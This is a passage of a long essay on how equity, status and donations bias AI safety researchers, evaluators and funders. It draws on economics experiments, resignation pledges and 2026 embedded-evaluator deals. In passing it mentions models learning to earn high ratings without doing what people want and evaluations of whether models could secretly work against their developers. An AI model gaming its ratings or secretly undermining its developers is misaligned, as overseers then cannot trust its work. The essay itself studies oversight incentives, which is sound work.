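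Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, let advisers choose. More than 9,000 people took part in their experiments. Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about either. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80% chance of paying $2, or a bad one, with a 40% chance. The adviser saw the result of one draw from B and earned 15 cents for recommending a particular product.

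If the draw paid nothing, the chance that B was bad rose from 50% to 75%. B was then worth $1.00 on average and A $1.20, so an adviser with a commission on B could gain 15 cents by recommending it, which would cost her client an average of 20 cents.

When the experimenters set the order and the commission conflicted with the client's interest, 79% of advisers who saw their commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. Seeing both on the same screen was about as bad as seeing the commission first. So a researcher probably gets little protection if she first thinks hard about a company while reading a job advertisement that states the salary.

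Given a free choice, 45% of ordinary online participants and 55% of people who said they worked in finance or law chose to see the draw before the commission. Many people cared enough about the order to pay for it. 30% still chose to see the draw first when that cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, and 41% still chose to see the commission first when that cost the same amount.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia gave advisers the order they wanted only three-quarters of the time, which let them separate the effect of the order from the kind of person who chose it. Among advisers who wanted to judge the products before seeing the commission, those who did were 9 percentage points less likely to recommend the commission-paying product against the client's interest. Wanting to be impartial wasn't enough, since advisers who wanted to judge first but saw the commission first gave self-serving advice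 about as often as those who wanted to see the commission first but had to judge first.

Multiplying the stakes by 10 or 100 made no significant difference, but those tests were small and the largest commission was only $15. The more selfish advisers were also more likely to ask to see the commission first, so the researchers who most need this safeguard may be the least inclined to use it.

A safety researcher can't be as ignorant of her incentive as these advisers were, because companies advertise their salaries. But she can still write her page before she knows how many shares she would get or has met her potential colleagues. That should weaken the pull of equity and colleagues. It does less to weaken the pull of prestige, because she already knows about that.

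The page also makes a later change of mind visible. Suppose she writes that there is a 40% chance that joining would do more good than her best alternative, and a week after the offer she says 65%. To justify the change, she needs evidence that is about 2.8 times as likely if joining is right as if it is wrong:

(0.65 ÷ 0.35) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 2.8

She may have found such evidence in her interviews. But if all she has learned since writing the page is the size of the share grant, she should go back to 40%.

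### Which audience makes people think harder?

Having to explain a decision to other people can improve judgement, but it doesn't always. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found mixed results. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people respect the audience, don't know its views, and are under no pressure to justify something they have already said or done.

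If people know what their audience thinks, they can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know, they have to prepare for objections from any side, which makes them criticise their own reasoning. Once they have committed themselves, they tend to put their effort into defending what they did.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list studies in which accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic and made them take contrary evidence more seriously. They also list studies in which it made people defensive, more willing to keep investing in a failing project, or more easily taken in by plausible but unsound arguments. Accountability can also change what people say in public without changing their private opinion. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with real advertising agency staff, in which accountability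 sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

A researcher's manager is a poor audience for her doubts about a release, because she knows what the manager hopes to hear. A famous critic of the company is not much better, because she also knows his views and can prepare the answers that usually satisfy people like him.

A researcher considering a job at an AI company should choose three people she respects who disagree with each other about AI companies. She then writes out her reasons for and against joining, knowing that one of the three, chosen by a die roll after she finishes, will question her. She needs to do this before she accepts, because a year later she would have a year of her life to justify and would probably produce better excuses. The procedure should mainly weaken the influence of colleagues and friends.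 It is extrapolated from experiments on other kinds of judgement, but it takes only a few evenings.

This advice conflicts somewhat with the written page. If she writes "this is a responsible company" and shows it to everyone, she then has a position to defend. It is safer to write down what she is unsure about and what evidence would settle it, and to show the page to only one friend.

### Considering the opposite

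Researchers can also argue against their own conclusions, for example by asking whether they would judge a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. In an experiment published in 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty some research to evaluate. Asking the students this question largely removed their bias, while telling them to be as objective as possible did little.

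Babcock and Loewenstein's review of bargaining describes a similar remedy for people who, unlike those students, had money at stake. Bargainers who listed the weaknesses in their own case became less biased and settled far more often, while just telling bargainers about the bias was not enough.

A researcher could check her judgement of each piece of evidence by asking what she would have concluded if it had been about a rival company. Suppose her employer delays a model for two months and she takes this as proof of caution. If she would have suspected a technical fault or a marketing decision at a rival, she should consider those explanations for her employer too. This exercise could reduce the bias from any incentive, because it tests her reasoning and doesn't depend on changing the incentive. But nobody makes her do it, and she is least likely to think of it when the evidence is welcome.

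### When should she leave?

A researcher can decide before she starts what would make her resign. Here is a condition that someone else could check:

*I will hand in my notice within 30 days if, before 2029, the company releases a new flagship model and 60 days later has not published the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. My friend will decide whether this has happened.*

And here is a bad one:

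*I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously.*

The bad condition expresses what she cares about, but in almost any situation she could argue that it hasn't been met. If the company breaks a promise but hires twenty more safety researchers that month, she can point to the hires. She may decide that it still takes safety more seriously than its rivals. Companies also usually change gradually, so there may never be a particular day on which it "stops".

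Stating a condition as a number can help her notice gradual change. Suppose her team gets ten weeks to test a new model, and the company shortens the period by a fifth with each release. The period falls to 8 weeks, then 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. Each cut may seem too small to resign over, but a commitment to resign if the period drops below five weeks would apply after the fourth. But her friend outside the company could not verify the testing period, and she may not be allowed to disclose it. She would need a trusted colleague to check conditions like this, while her friend checks those that depend on public information.

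Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a longer account of his departure over the Pentagon contract, describes the same problem in a company's rules. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, and Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract that year because of them. In February 2025 it removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. It now appears to judge applications by whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Turner objects that a principle should stop people from talking themselves into something later, and a promise to weigh benefits and harms when the time comes can't do that.

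Precise conditions can also fail. The company could publish an empty report on time, and under the good condition above she wouldn't have to leave, even though the report didn't serve the condition's purpose. To reduce this problem she needs several conditions, and even if none of them has applied, that doesn't prove she ought to stay. A lawsuit could also delay a thorough report by a week, and she would have to leave a job where she was useful. She can make this less likely by letting her friend grant one short extension.

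A researcher's conditions for resigning shouldn't depend on other people leaving too. Turner thought a joint threat to resign by several senior employees would be fragile, because Google could offer the most senior ones $15 million each to stay. If a few accepted, the rest would stop believing that resigning would achieve anything. A researcher can add that a bonus offered after a condition is met won't change her decision.

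A researcher can decide in advance what would make her leave. These conditions mainly counter the influence of equity and salary, which make staying more attractive each year, and of colleagues, who may persuade her that the latest change is normal. Money set aside for leaving helps her afford to act on the conditions. There is little evidence that people keep such promises, and the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons is not encouraging.

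### Recording forecasts

Researchers can write down the probability that they will leave their job within the year, which forces them to treat leaving as a real possibility before they have a pressing reason to go. On 1 January 2026, Turner recorded a prediction on Fatebook, a website for tracking forecasts, about whether he would leave Google DeepMind that year. He had left by June. He seems to have remembered the prediction only afterwards, so it probably didn't influence his decision.

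It also lets a researcher test whether she means her leaving conditions. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the company will do something she has promised to resign over, but only a 5% chance that she will leave this year for any reason. Then the chance that she would actually resign if it happened is at most:

5% ÷ 30% = 1 in 6

Either she doesn't believe her own promise or one of the two estimates is wrong. It is much better to learn this in January than after the company has done it.

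Recording forecasts about an employer also helps researchers learn whose assurances to trust. Throughout March 2026, senior managers told Turner that Google's leadership would not accept a contract allowing the Pentagon every lawful use. He wrote a memo arguing that it probably would, citing its record of complying with the government when less was at stake. Google signed in April. One correct forecast might be luck, but someone who had recorded both predictions would have a reason to discount the managers' next reassurance.

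A researcher's forecasting record can be misleading. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people held accountable for their accuracy can inflate it by making easy predictions, or by claiming that a failed forecast was merely early. The researcher should therefore let someone else choose some of the questions, and set a date for judging each forecast. Some forecasts will also change what happens. If she warns that a safeguard has a 70% chance of failing and the company fixes it in response, her forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

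Regularly scoring a researcher's predictions should weaken anything that biases her towards her employer, including loyalty to colleagues. It won't help much with the most important questions, such as whether the company makes a catastrophe less likely, because nobody can score predictions about those within a year.

### Reducing the stake without donating it

Turner had thought about his incentives well before the dispute. In the online dialogue *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?* (TurnTrout is his username), he discussed how to stop his wealth from depending on Google's share price. He wanted to judge decisions about releasing models without wondering whether a riskier choice would make him richer. He first thought of declining the equity, until he realised how much of his pay it made up.

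The simplest method is to ask for a salary with no shares, though many companies are reluctant to agree. Another is to take a financial position that gains when the shares fall. Suppose a researcher at Google DeepMind expects 1,000 shares to vest. She could borrow 1,000 shares and sell them now, which is called selling short. If the price then drops by $10, she loses $10,000 on her own shares and gains $10,000 on the short sale.

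The short sale is much cheaper for her than a pledge because she keeps the value of her pay. But it removes only her interest in the share price. She would still forfeit the shares if she resigned, and the short sale could make resigning cost her even more. If the price rose to $400 and she left before the shares vested, she would owe $100,000 on the short sale and have no shares to pay it with. Many employers also forbid staff to bet against the company.

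She could instead sell someone the right to receive her shares when they vest. According to the dialogue, the buyer would then want her to stay until the shares vested, whatever she thought of the company. Her salary and job security would still depend somewhat on how well Google was doing.

One commenter on the dialogue gave a reason to arrange this early. They would trust Turner more with a decision to stop a dangerous project if he had already signed a contract that made him indifferent to Google's share price. But another commenter suspected that Google would be slightly more likely to promote people with a stake in its share price. If so, a researcher who gets rid of her exposure may also lose some influence.

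When Turner was joining Google, someone promised to consider him "a massive jerk" if he did anything selfish because of his Google stock. After Turner resigned, the same person wrote that the promise had been unnecessary. Such a promise sets a researcher's wish for respect against her wish for money, and it could work if she cares about the other person's opinion. But nobody can see whether a decision was selfish. A friend could instead promise to think badly of her if she stayed after a specific condition she had set for leaving was met, which would be easier to judge.

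### Leo Gao's pledge

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has proposed a pledge for safety staff at AI companies. It concerns what they work on, not what they earn:

| What the researcher promises | Pull it mainly weakens | How she could argue her way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to work on capabilities | Status and promotion | She classes the project as safety work |
| To consider whether each project does more good than harm, even if the company calls it safety, and to take it only if it does | All of them | She overestimates the good |
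| To remember that capabilities work or "fake safety" may win promotion or respect more easily, and to resist | Status and promotion | She believes she is already resisting |
| To keep in touch with people outside the companies whose views on safety she respects, and expose her plans to their criticism | Colleagues | She chooses critics who like her |

The third promise has the least evidence, since Pronin and colleagues found that telling people about a bias did little to help them see it in themselves. The fourth, which Gao added later, fits the research on accountability best, as long as she consults the critics before starting a project and can't predict what they will say.

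Gao thinks the average safety work at AI companies probably does harm, but that some of it is good and finding the good projects takes a lot of thought. He wants the pledge to push people to do that thinking. He says he has followed roughly these rules for his five years at OpenAI, though he never formally promised to.

The main objection is that safety work can't be separated from capabilities work, and one critic gave training on human ratings as an example. Gao's own choices suggest that the two can be separated. He said his pledge would have barred him from improving that training method and from helping to write the rules for how models should behave, and that he had turned down many chances to do such work. The closest he came was studying how the method fails when a model learns to earn high ratings without doing what people want.

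But his line excludes a lot. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write that kind of document for Claude, and he considered it safety work. Since two careful people can read the first promise in opposite ways, a researcher can choose the reading that suits her.

Refusing capabilities work also has drawbacks. The same critic said that people may give up a great deal of safety to avoid a little capabilities work, because contributions to capabilities are easier to see than contributions to safety. Another participant thought that refusing such work was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing good. He wanted researchers to ask whether a project comes close to the most good they could do, counting any harm from faster AI development. Someone replied in defence of Gao's stricter wording that people naturally overestimate the good they do and underestimate the harm, so a rule biased in the opposite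 direction may correct for this.

Which side is right depends on how biased the researcher is. Suppose that half of the projects mixing safety and capabilities do 4 units of good and half do 6 units of harm. With perfect judgement she would accept only the good ones and average 2 units per project on offer. With no judgement at all she would accept everything and average −1. A ban gives her zero. If she accepts all the good projects and a fraction *f* of the harmful ones, her average is:

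(0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 6 × *f*) = 2 − 3*f*

The ban is better only if *f*, the share of harmful projects she would accept, is above two-thirds. With these invented numbers, a moderately biased researcher should judge each case individually. If the harmful projects did 20 units of harm, the ban would be better once she accepted more than one in five of them.

Another objection is that the pledge gives her a new reason to deceive herself. Someone who has promised to do only beneficial work will want to believe that her current project is beneficial, especially if dropping it would annoy her manager. The participant who raised this objection thought the pledge would still do more good than harm. The outside critics could help if they decided, instead of her, whether a doubtful project broke the promise, but Gao's version only requires her to listen to them.

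### Promising never to join

Another participant suggested that people who worry about AI should promise not to seek jobs at the companies developing the most advanced systems. The promise would keep them away from an employer that puts capability before safety. If many people made it, each would also know that others were worried enough to change their careers. He saw it as a supplement to pledges by employees.

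A researcher who keeps this promise never has a company salary, equity, promotion or colleagues to bias her. It is easy to check whether she has kept it, because an employer is hard to hide. The promise could also reduce bias in people who have never worked at a company. The patent examiners in Tabakovic and Wollmann's study favoured firms that might hire them, and a researcher who has publicly ruled out a job at Anthropic has less reason to please it.

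A sceptic replied that few people would keep the promise, and pointed to how lightly Google's senior staff had treated theirs. A more serious problem is that joining may be the right decision. A researcher who promises at 25 never to join can't help without breaking her word if, at 30, she is one of the few people able to fix a dangerous flaw in a company's newest model. The critic who warned about the downsides of refusing capabilities work guessed that if worried researchers left the field while most of the unworried stayed, AI development would slow by 1% and awareness of the danger among those working in the field would fall by 10%. He had no data for either number, but his worry about who would be left is reasonable.

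A three-year promise would avoid the worst of this. It would cover the period when a young researcher is forming her views and is most likely to adjust them to suit a future employer. When it ended, she could write a new page about the company and decide again.

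## What can employers, evaluators and funders do?

Organisations could directly change the incentives of the researchers, managers and outside evaluators they pay. One researcher's promises do nothing about the conflicts of interest of the others who judge the same model.

### Cash instead of equity

The simplest proposal is Scholl's, in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. He wants companies to pay cash to the staff who decide whether new models are safe to build and release, so that those employees don't lose huge sums by raising the alarm.

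Carlsmith, in his reply to Scholl, distinguished four versions of the idea. Each has a different drawback:

| Who gives up equity | What they get instead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Cash of equal value | It costs the company a lot of cash |
| Safety staff | Cash of equal value | The company has to decide who counts as safety staff |
| Safety staff | Nothing | Capabilities jobs pay far more, so some researchers switch |
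| Safety staff who volunteer, perhaps under social pressure | Nothing | Those who care most about money keep their shares |

Replacing safety staff's equity with cash of the same value seems the most promising version, but the two won't stay equal for long. The Anthropic researcher in the earlier example would get $550,000 a year in cash, which is her salary plus her equity at the listing price. If the shares then rose to $126, a colleague who had kept the equity would earn about $615,000. The company could raise her pay to match, but if she expected that, her pay would depend on the share price again. It would be safer to fix her cash pay for four years and accept that she will sometimes earn less and sometimes more than her colleagues.

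The cost of replacing equity with cash depends on how many employees the company includes. One participant in the discussion estimated that mid-level staff at the big AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so a company with a thousand of them would need an extra $600 million in cash every year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk, and that a successful company can sell more shares to investors and pay its staff with the proceeds. The 2026 figures support them. At Anthropic's average stock cost per employee, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost about $42 million a year, or 0.6% of the company's spending on staff.

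Deciding who should go without equity is harder. Executives usually make the final decision about a release, and engineers who own shares supply much of the evidence. If the rule covered only evaluators, other staff would be reluctant to move into evaluation, since an engineer might have to give up a large grant to spend a year testing models. One participant would have preferred to take equity away from all technical and policy staff, so that more people could look at the evidence without this bias, but thought it might be too expensive.

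Another objection is that colleagues may be more willing to listen to evaluators who share their losses and seem loyal to the company. Someone replied that if a company judges a warning by how loyal the evaluator seems, its system for managing risk is broken. The participant who had raised the objection agreed, but didn't expect companies to have a working system. He still thought companies should pay evaluators in cash.

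The disagreement is about whether evaluators stay silent more often than companies ignore them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators paid in equity raise 60% of the alarms they should and the company acts on 70% of those. It then deals with 42% of serious problems. Evaluators paid in cash might raise 80% of the alarms, but if colleagues trust them less and the company acts on only half, it deals with 40%, which is slightly worse than with equity. If the company had decided in advance what it would do after each kind of test result, and so still acted on 70% of alarms, it would deal with 56%. Cash pay therefore works best alongside rules that leave managers less room to ignore a warning.

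The discussion also produced two more unusual schemes. One would pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then award them a huge prize. That would exclude anyone without savings, and people short of money are easy to pressure. It would also fail for the worst risks, because nobody could collect a prize after a catastrophe. The other, "windfall equity", would pay out only if AI safely made the world much better, which someone would have to judge, possibly decades later.

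Paying safety researchers in cash instead of shares matters less at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, because a single model affects Alphabet's value less. Suppose delaying a model cuts the value of a company's AI business by 10%. If AI made up all of Anthropic's value but a fifth of Alphabet's, a researcher with $500,000 in shares would lose $50,000 at Anthropic and $10,000 at Google DeepMind. The difference will shrink if AI comes to make up more of Alphabet's value.

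Managers can still dismiss an evaluator with a cash salary or refuse to promote her. An experiment in India shows what can happen when a business loses this kind of power over the person examining it.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as companies do in financial accounting. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected about half of 473 factories and worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for them (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

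For two years, the researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, with higher pay for readings closer to the engineers'. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

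Under the old system, many of the reports were false. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors put 73% of factories just under the limit, where a reading would look acceptable without attracting attention, while the engineers found only 19% there. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, which was probably too little to cover the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them.

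The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come merely from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average is sensitive to a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

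This is strong evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks auditors can change what they report. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it doesn't show the effect of changing only who chooses or only who pays. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomized.

The experiment is also better evidence about dishonesty than about motivated reasoning. An auditor who invents a number knows it is false, and the fear of an unannounced visit can stop him. A safety researcher who sincerely underestimates a risk isn't lying, so she can't be deterred in the same way. Repeating her tests could still expose the mistake, and an evaluator who expects a repeat may be more careful.

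A similar system for AI would need all of these parts:

| In Gujarat | For AI models | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors at random | An outside body assigns evaluators to companies | Few organisations have the skills |
| A central fund paid a flat fee | AI companies pay into a common fund | A company could leave a voluntary fund |
| Engineers repeated 20% of the readings | A second evaluator repeats some tests unannounced | Both evaluators need the same version of the model |
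| Accurate auditors earned more | Evaluators earn more when repeated tests confirm their results | Two honest evaluators may disagree |
| The regulator could punish factories | Somebody has the power to delay a release | American companies have made only voluntary promises |

Repeating a fifth of the tests would catch a good deal of cheating. If an evaluator falsified five results, the chance that a second evaluator would repeat at least one of them is about:

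1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

But the engineers in Gujarat measured the same chemicals with the same standard equipment, and AI evaluators have no methods as reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to make test results informative about other situations. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might therefore encourage both to run only the easiest, most predictable tests.

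The regulator's powers also matter. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the factories that submitted audits, so factories had good reason to fear an honest report. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary, so an AI company could receive a damning report and release the model anyway.

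### Why disclosure can backfire

Organisations often deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it, which is much easier than removing it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain describes an experiment on disclosure that he, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran with 147 students. Some students acted as advisers, who examined jars of coins closely and suggested what each was worth. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate, earning more if it was accurate.

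One group of advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate. Their suggestions averaged $16.48, within a dollar of what they privately thought the jars were worth. Other advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When the estimators didn't know this, these advisers suggested an average of $20.16, or $3.32 more than their own private estimates. When the estimators did know, the advisers suggested an average of $24.16, more than $7 above their private estimates. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

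Cain gives two explanations for why advisers may exaggerate when readers have been warned. They may expect a warned reader to discount their advice, and they may feel that the warning makes exaggeration fair. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in later experiments.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) first repeated the result with a different task. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled. They advised people who could see only a small corner of the grid, and earned more if those people guessed too high. Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed overstated the number by an average of 92 dots, compared with 29 for those whose conflict stayed secret. People who were told about the conflict trusted their advisers less but still guessed worse than people who weren't told.

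Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers refuse the conflict and earn money for an accurate guess instead. When advisers would have to disclose the conflict, the share who accepted it fell from 63% to 33%, and the share of advisees who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most of the advisers who refused gave an ethical reason, and refusing cost them money on average. In another experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. In the voluntary version, however, advisees could see when an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

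An AI company would probably gain little by announcing that all its evaluators own shares. If it let them take cash instead and published each evaluator's choice, more of them might choose cash, because they could say they had no shares. It should ask them to choose before they start the job, while declining the equity is still easy.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny, and outside the laboratory people have more time to learn whom to trust. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory studies of disclosure have had mixed results, but argue that those that found it helpful often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Disclosure is less useful when the adviser believes what she says, because neither she nor her readers know how far to correct for the bias.

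### What rules exist in 2026?

AI companies expect more independence from outsiders than from their own staff. Transformer reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside bodies that review its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pays its safety staff partly in equity.

Courts and public bodies often rely on recusal, in which a person with a financial interest steps aside from a decision. At a company where almost everyone owns shares, this would leave few people to decide. Such a company could still bar people from approving a safety report if their shares are worth more than, say, a year's salary. That would exclude many early employees, who often know the most, but they could give evidence without voting.

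METR doesn't take money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it had been stricter than this in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need donors because the government funds it. Its staff are civil servants, and the Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any shares whose value their work could affect and to follow instructions to sell or otherwise manage those shares.

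Other organisations are less strict or less explicit. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found in early 2026 that three nonprofits working on the dangers of AI (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI) had no published policy on donations from AI company staff.

Even an evaluator with no shares may hope to work for the company she is judging, and these rules don't address that. She might favour the company, as the patent examiners favoured their future employers. Evaluators could promise not to work for a company for a year or two after assessing it. But organisations that pay less than METR might struggle to recruit people on those terms.

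### How far have embedded evaluators come?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them employee-level access. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators could observe a model during training and question the people who build it, while outside testers often see only the finished model.

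Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Accenture therefore has much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, and its other business with Anthropic gives it more to lose. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

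METR's arrangement is much more independent. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined cuts. METR may publicly object to a cut without revealing what Anthropic removed.

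Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators should own no shares in the developer and receive no funding from it, a standard that Accenture doesn't meet.

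Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR could probably still embarrass Anthropic by announcing that it had lost access, which gives METR some protection.

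OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who rely on staff interviews will find it harder to do their work.

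On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but points out that they get only the access each project needs, which is less than Altman promised.

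OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The early signs from METR are encouraging. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, notes that METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, while agreeing that the risk was low. METR also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also by thezvi, uses this estimate to argue that Anthropic had no good basis for deciding that its new model stayed below one of the company's danger thresholds. An evaluator afraid of Anthropic might have kept the estimate vague.

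Neither company has anything like Gujarat's repeat readings. OpenAI's four evaluators each have a different focus, so the other three might not notice a mistake by Apollo. The companies could fix this cheaply by asking two evaluators to answer some of the same questions without seeing each other's work.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. If AI companies pay them, evaluators may fear losing a customer. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, but that money comes from donors, who can also have conflicts of interest.

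### Funders with a stake

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. He now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder.

Karnofsky has been fairly open about this. When readers raised the matter online, he edited a post to say that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic, and added that she also had equity in OpenAI. Like Anthropic's other founders, she has made a non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but the pledge doesn't cover her OpenAI equity. He doesn't disclose the amounts, because he thinks readers can judge his statements without them.

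The rough size of the Anthropic stake is now largely public. If Amodei owns about as much as her co-founder Jack Clark, the household will still have more than $4 billion in Anthropic shares after she fulfills her pledge.

While exploring work on safety standards for AI companies, Karnofsky said he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He thought he might have to limit himself to giving advice, or leave the area. He later led the development of Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show the risks were under control.

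The new policy may be better than the old one. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and companies may well be more willing to keep them. He also objects when people assume he agrees with Anthropic on an issue because of his marriage, and says they have been wrong more than once. But readers can't tell from his disclosures what someone without the stake would have written. He can't reasonably avoid the financial interest, and Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment suggests that disclosure works badly in such cases. He could have avoided that particular job, though, and once considered doing so.

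### Charities that expect Anthropic money

Anthropic's staff have promised far more money to charity than most AI safety organisations have ever had, and the company's donation match adds to it. Transformer reports that Karnofsky has noted that employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky.

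In an online discussion, one participant worried that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, might criticise Anthropic less and OpenAI more, or propose laws that happen to suit Anthropic. A charity could hold back merely because it imagined its donors would be offended, even if no donor had threatened it. Outsiders might also start to distrust everything the movement said about AI, and OpenAI would have a reason to encourage that distrust.

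Suppose a charity has a budget of $5 million and expects $2 million of it to come from Anthropic staff. If its director thinks a report criticizing Anthropic has a one in ten chance of driving those donors away, publishing it has an expected cost of $200,000, about the cost of one employee. She might delay the report and ask for another round of checks that she wouldn't require for a report on OpenAI.

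Donors can also bias the field by choosing whom to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Her accusation isn't proof, since a funder can reject a group because it thinks the group's work is poor. But if staff at AI companies mostly give to organisations that share their views, those organisations will grow faster than their critics, even if no organisation changes what it says.

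There are several good replies to this concern. Much of the money may go to causes such as malaria prevention, where Anthropic's reputation hardly matters. Some Anthropic employees are deeply worried about AI and might want to fund the company's critics. Charities also care about their own reputations, so some might be harder on Anthropic to prove their independence. Refusing the money would also mean less safety research, which is a serious loss if the research is good.

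Charities can keep most of the benefit of donations from AI company staff while reducing the risk of donor influence. They could cap donations from the staff of any one company at a tenth of their budget, and ask for several years' money in advance so that a donor who dislikes a report can't withdraw the money for next month's salaries. Donors could give to a shared fund whose grantmakers own no shares in AI companies and don't tell donors which charities the fund supports. Organisations that formally evaluate Anthropic should refuse its employees' money altogether.

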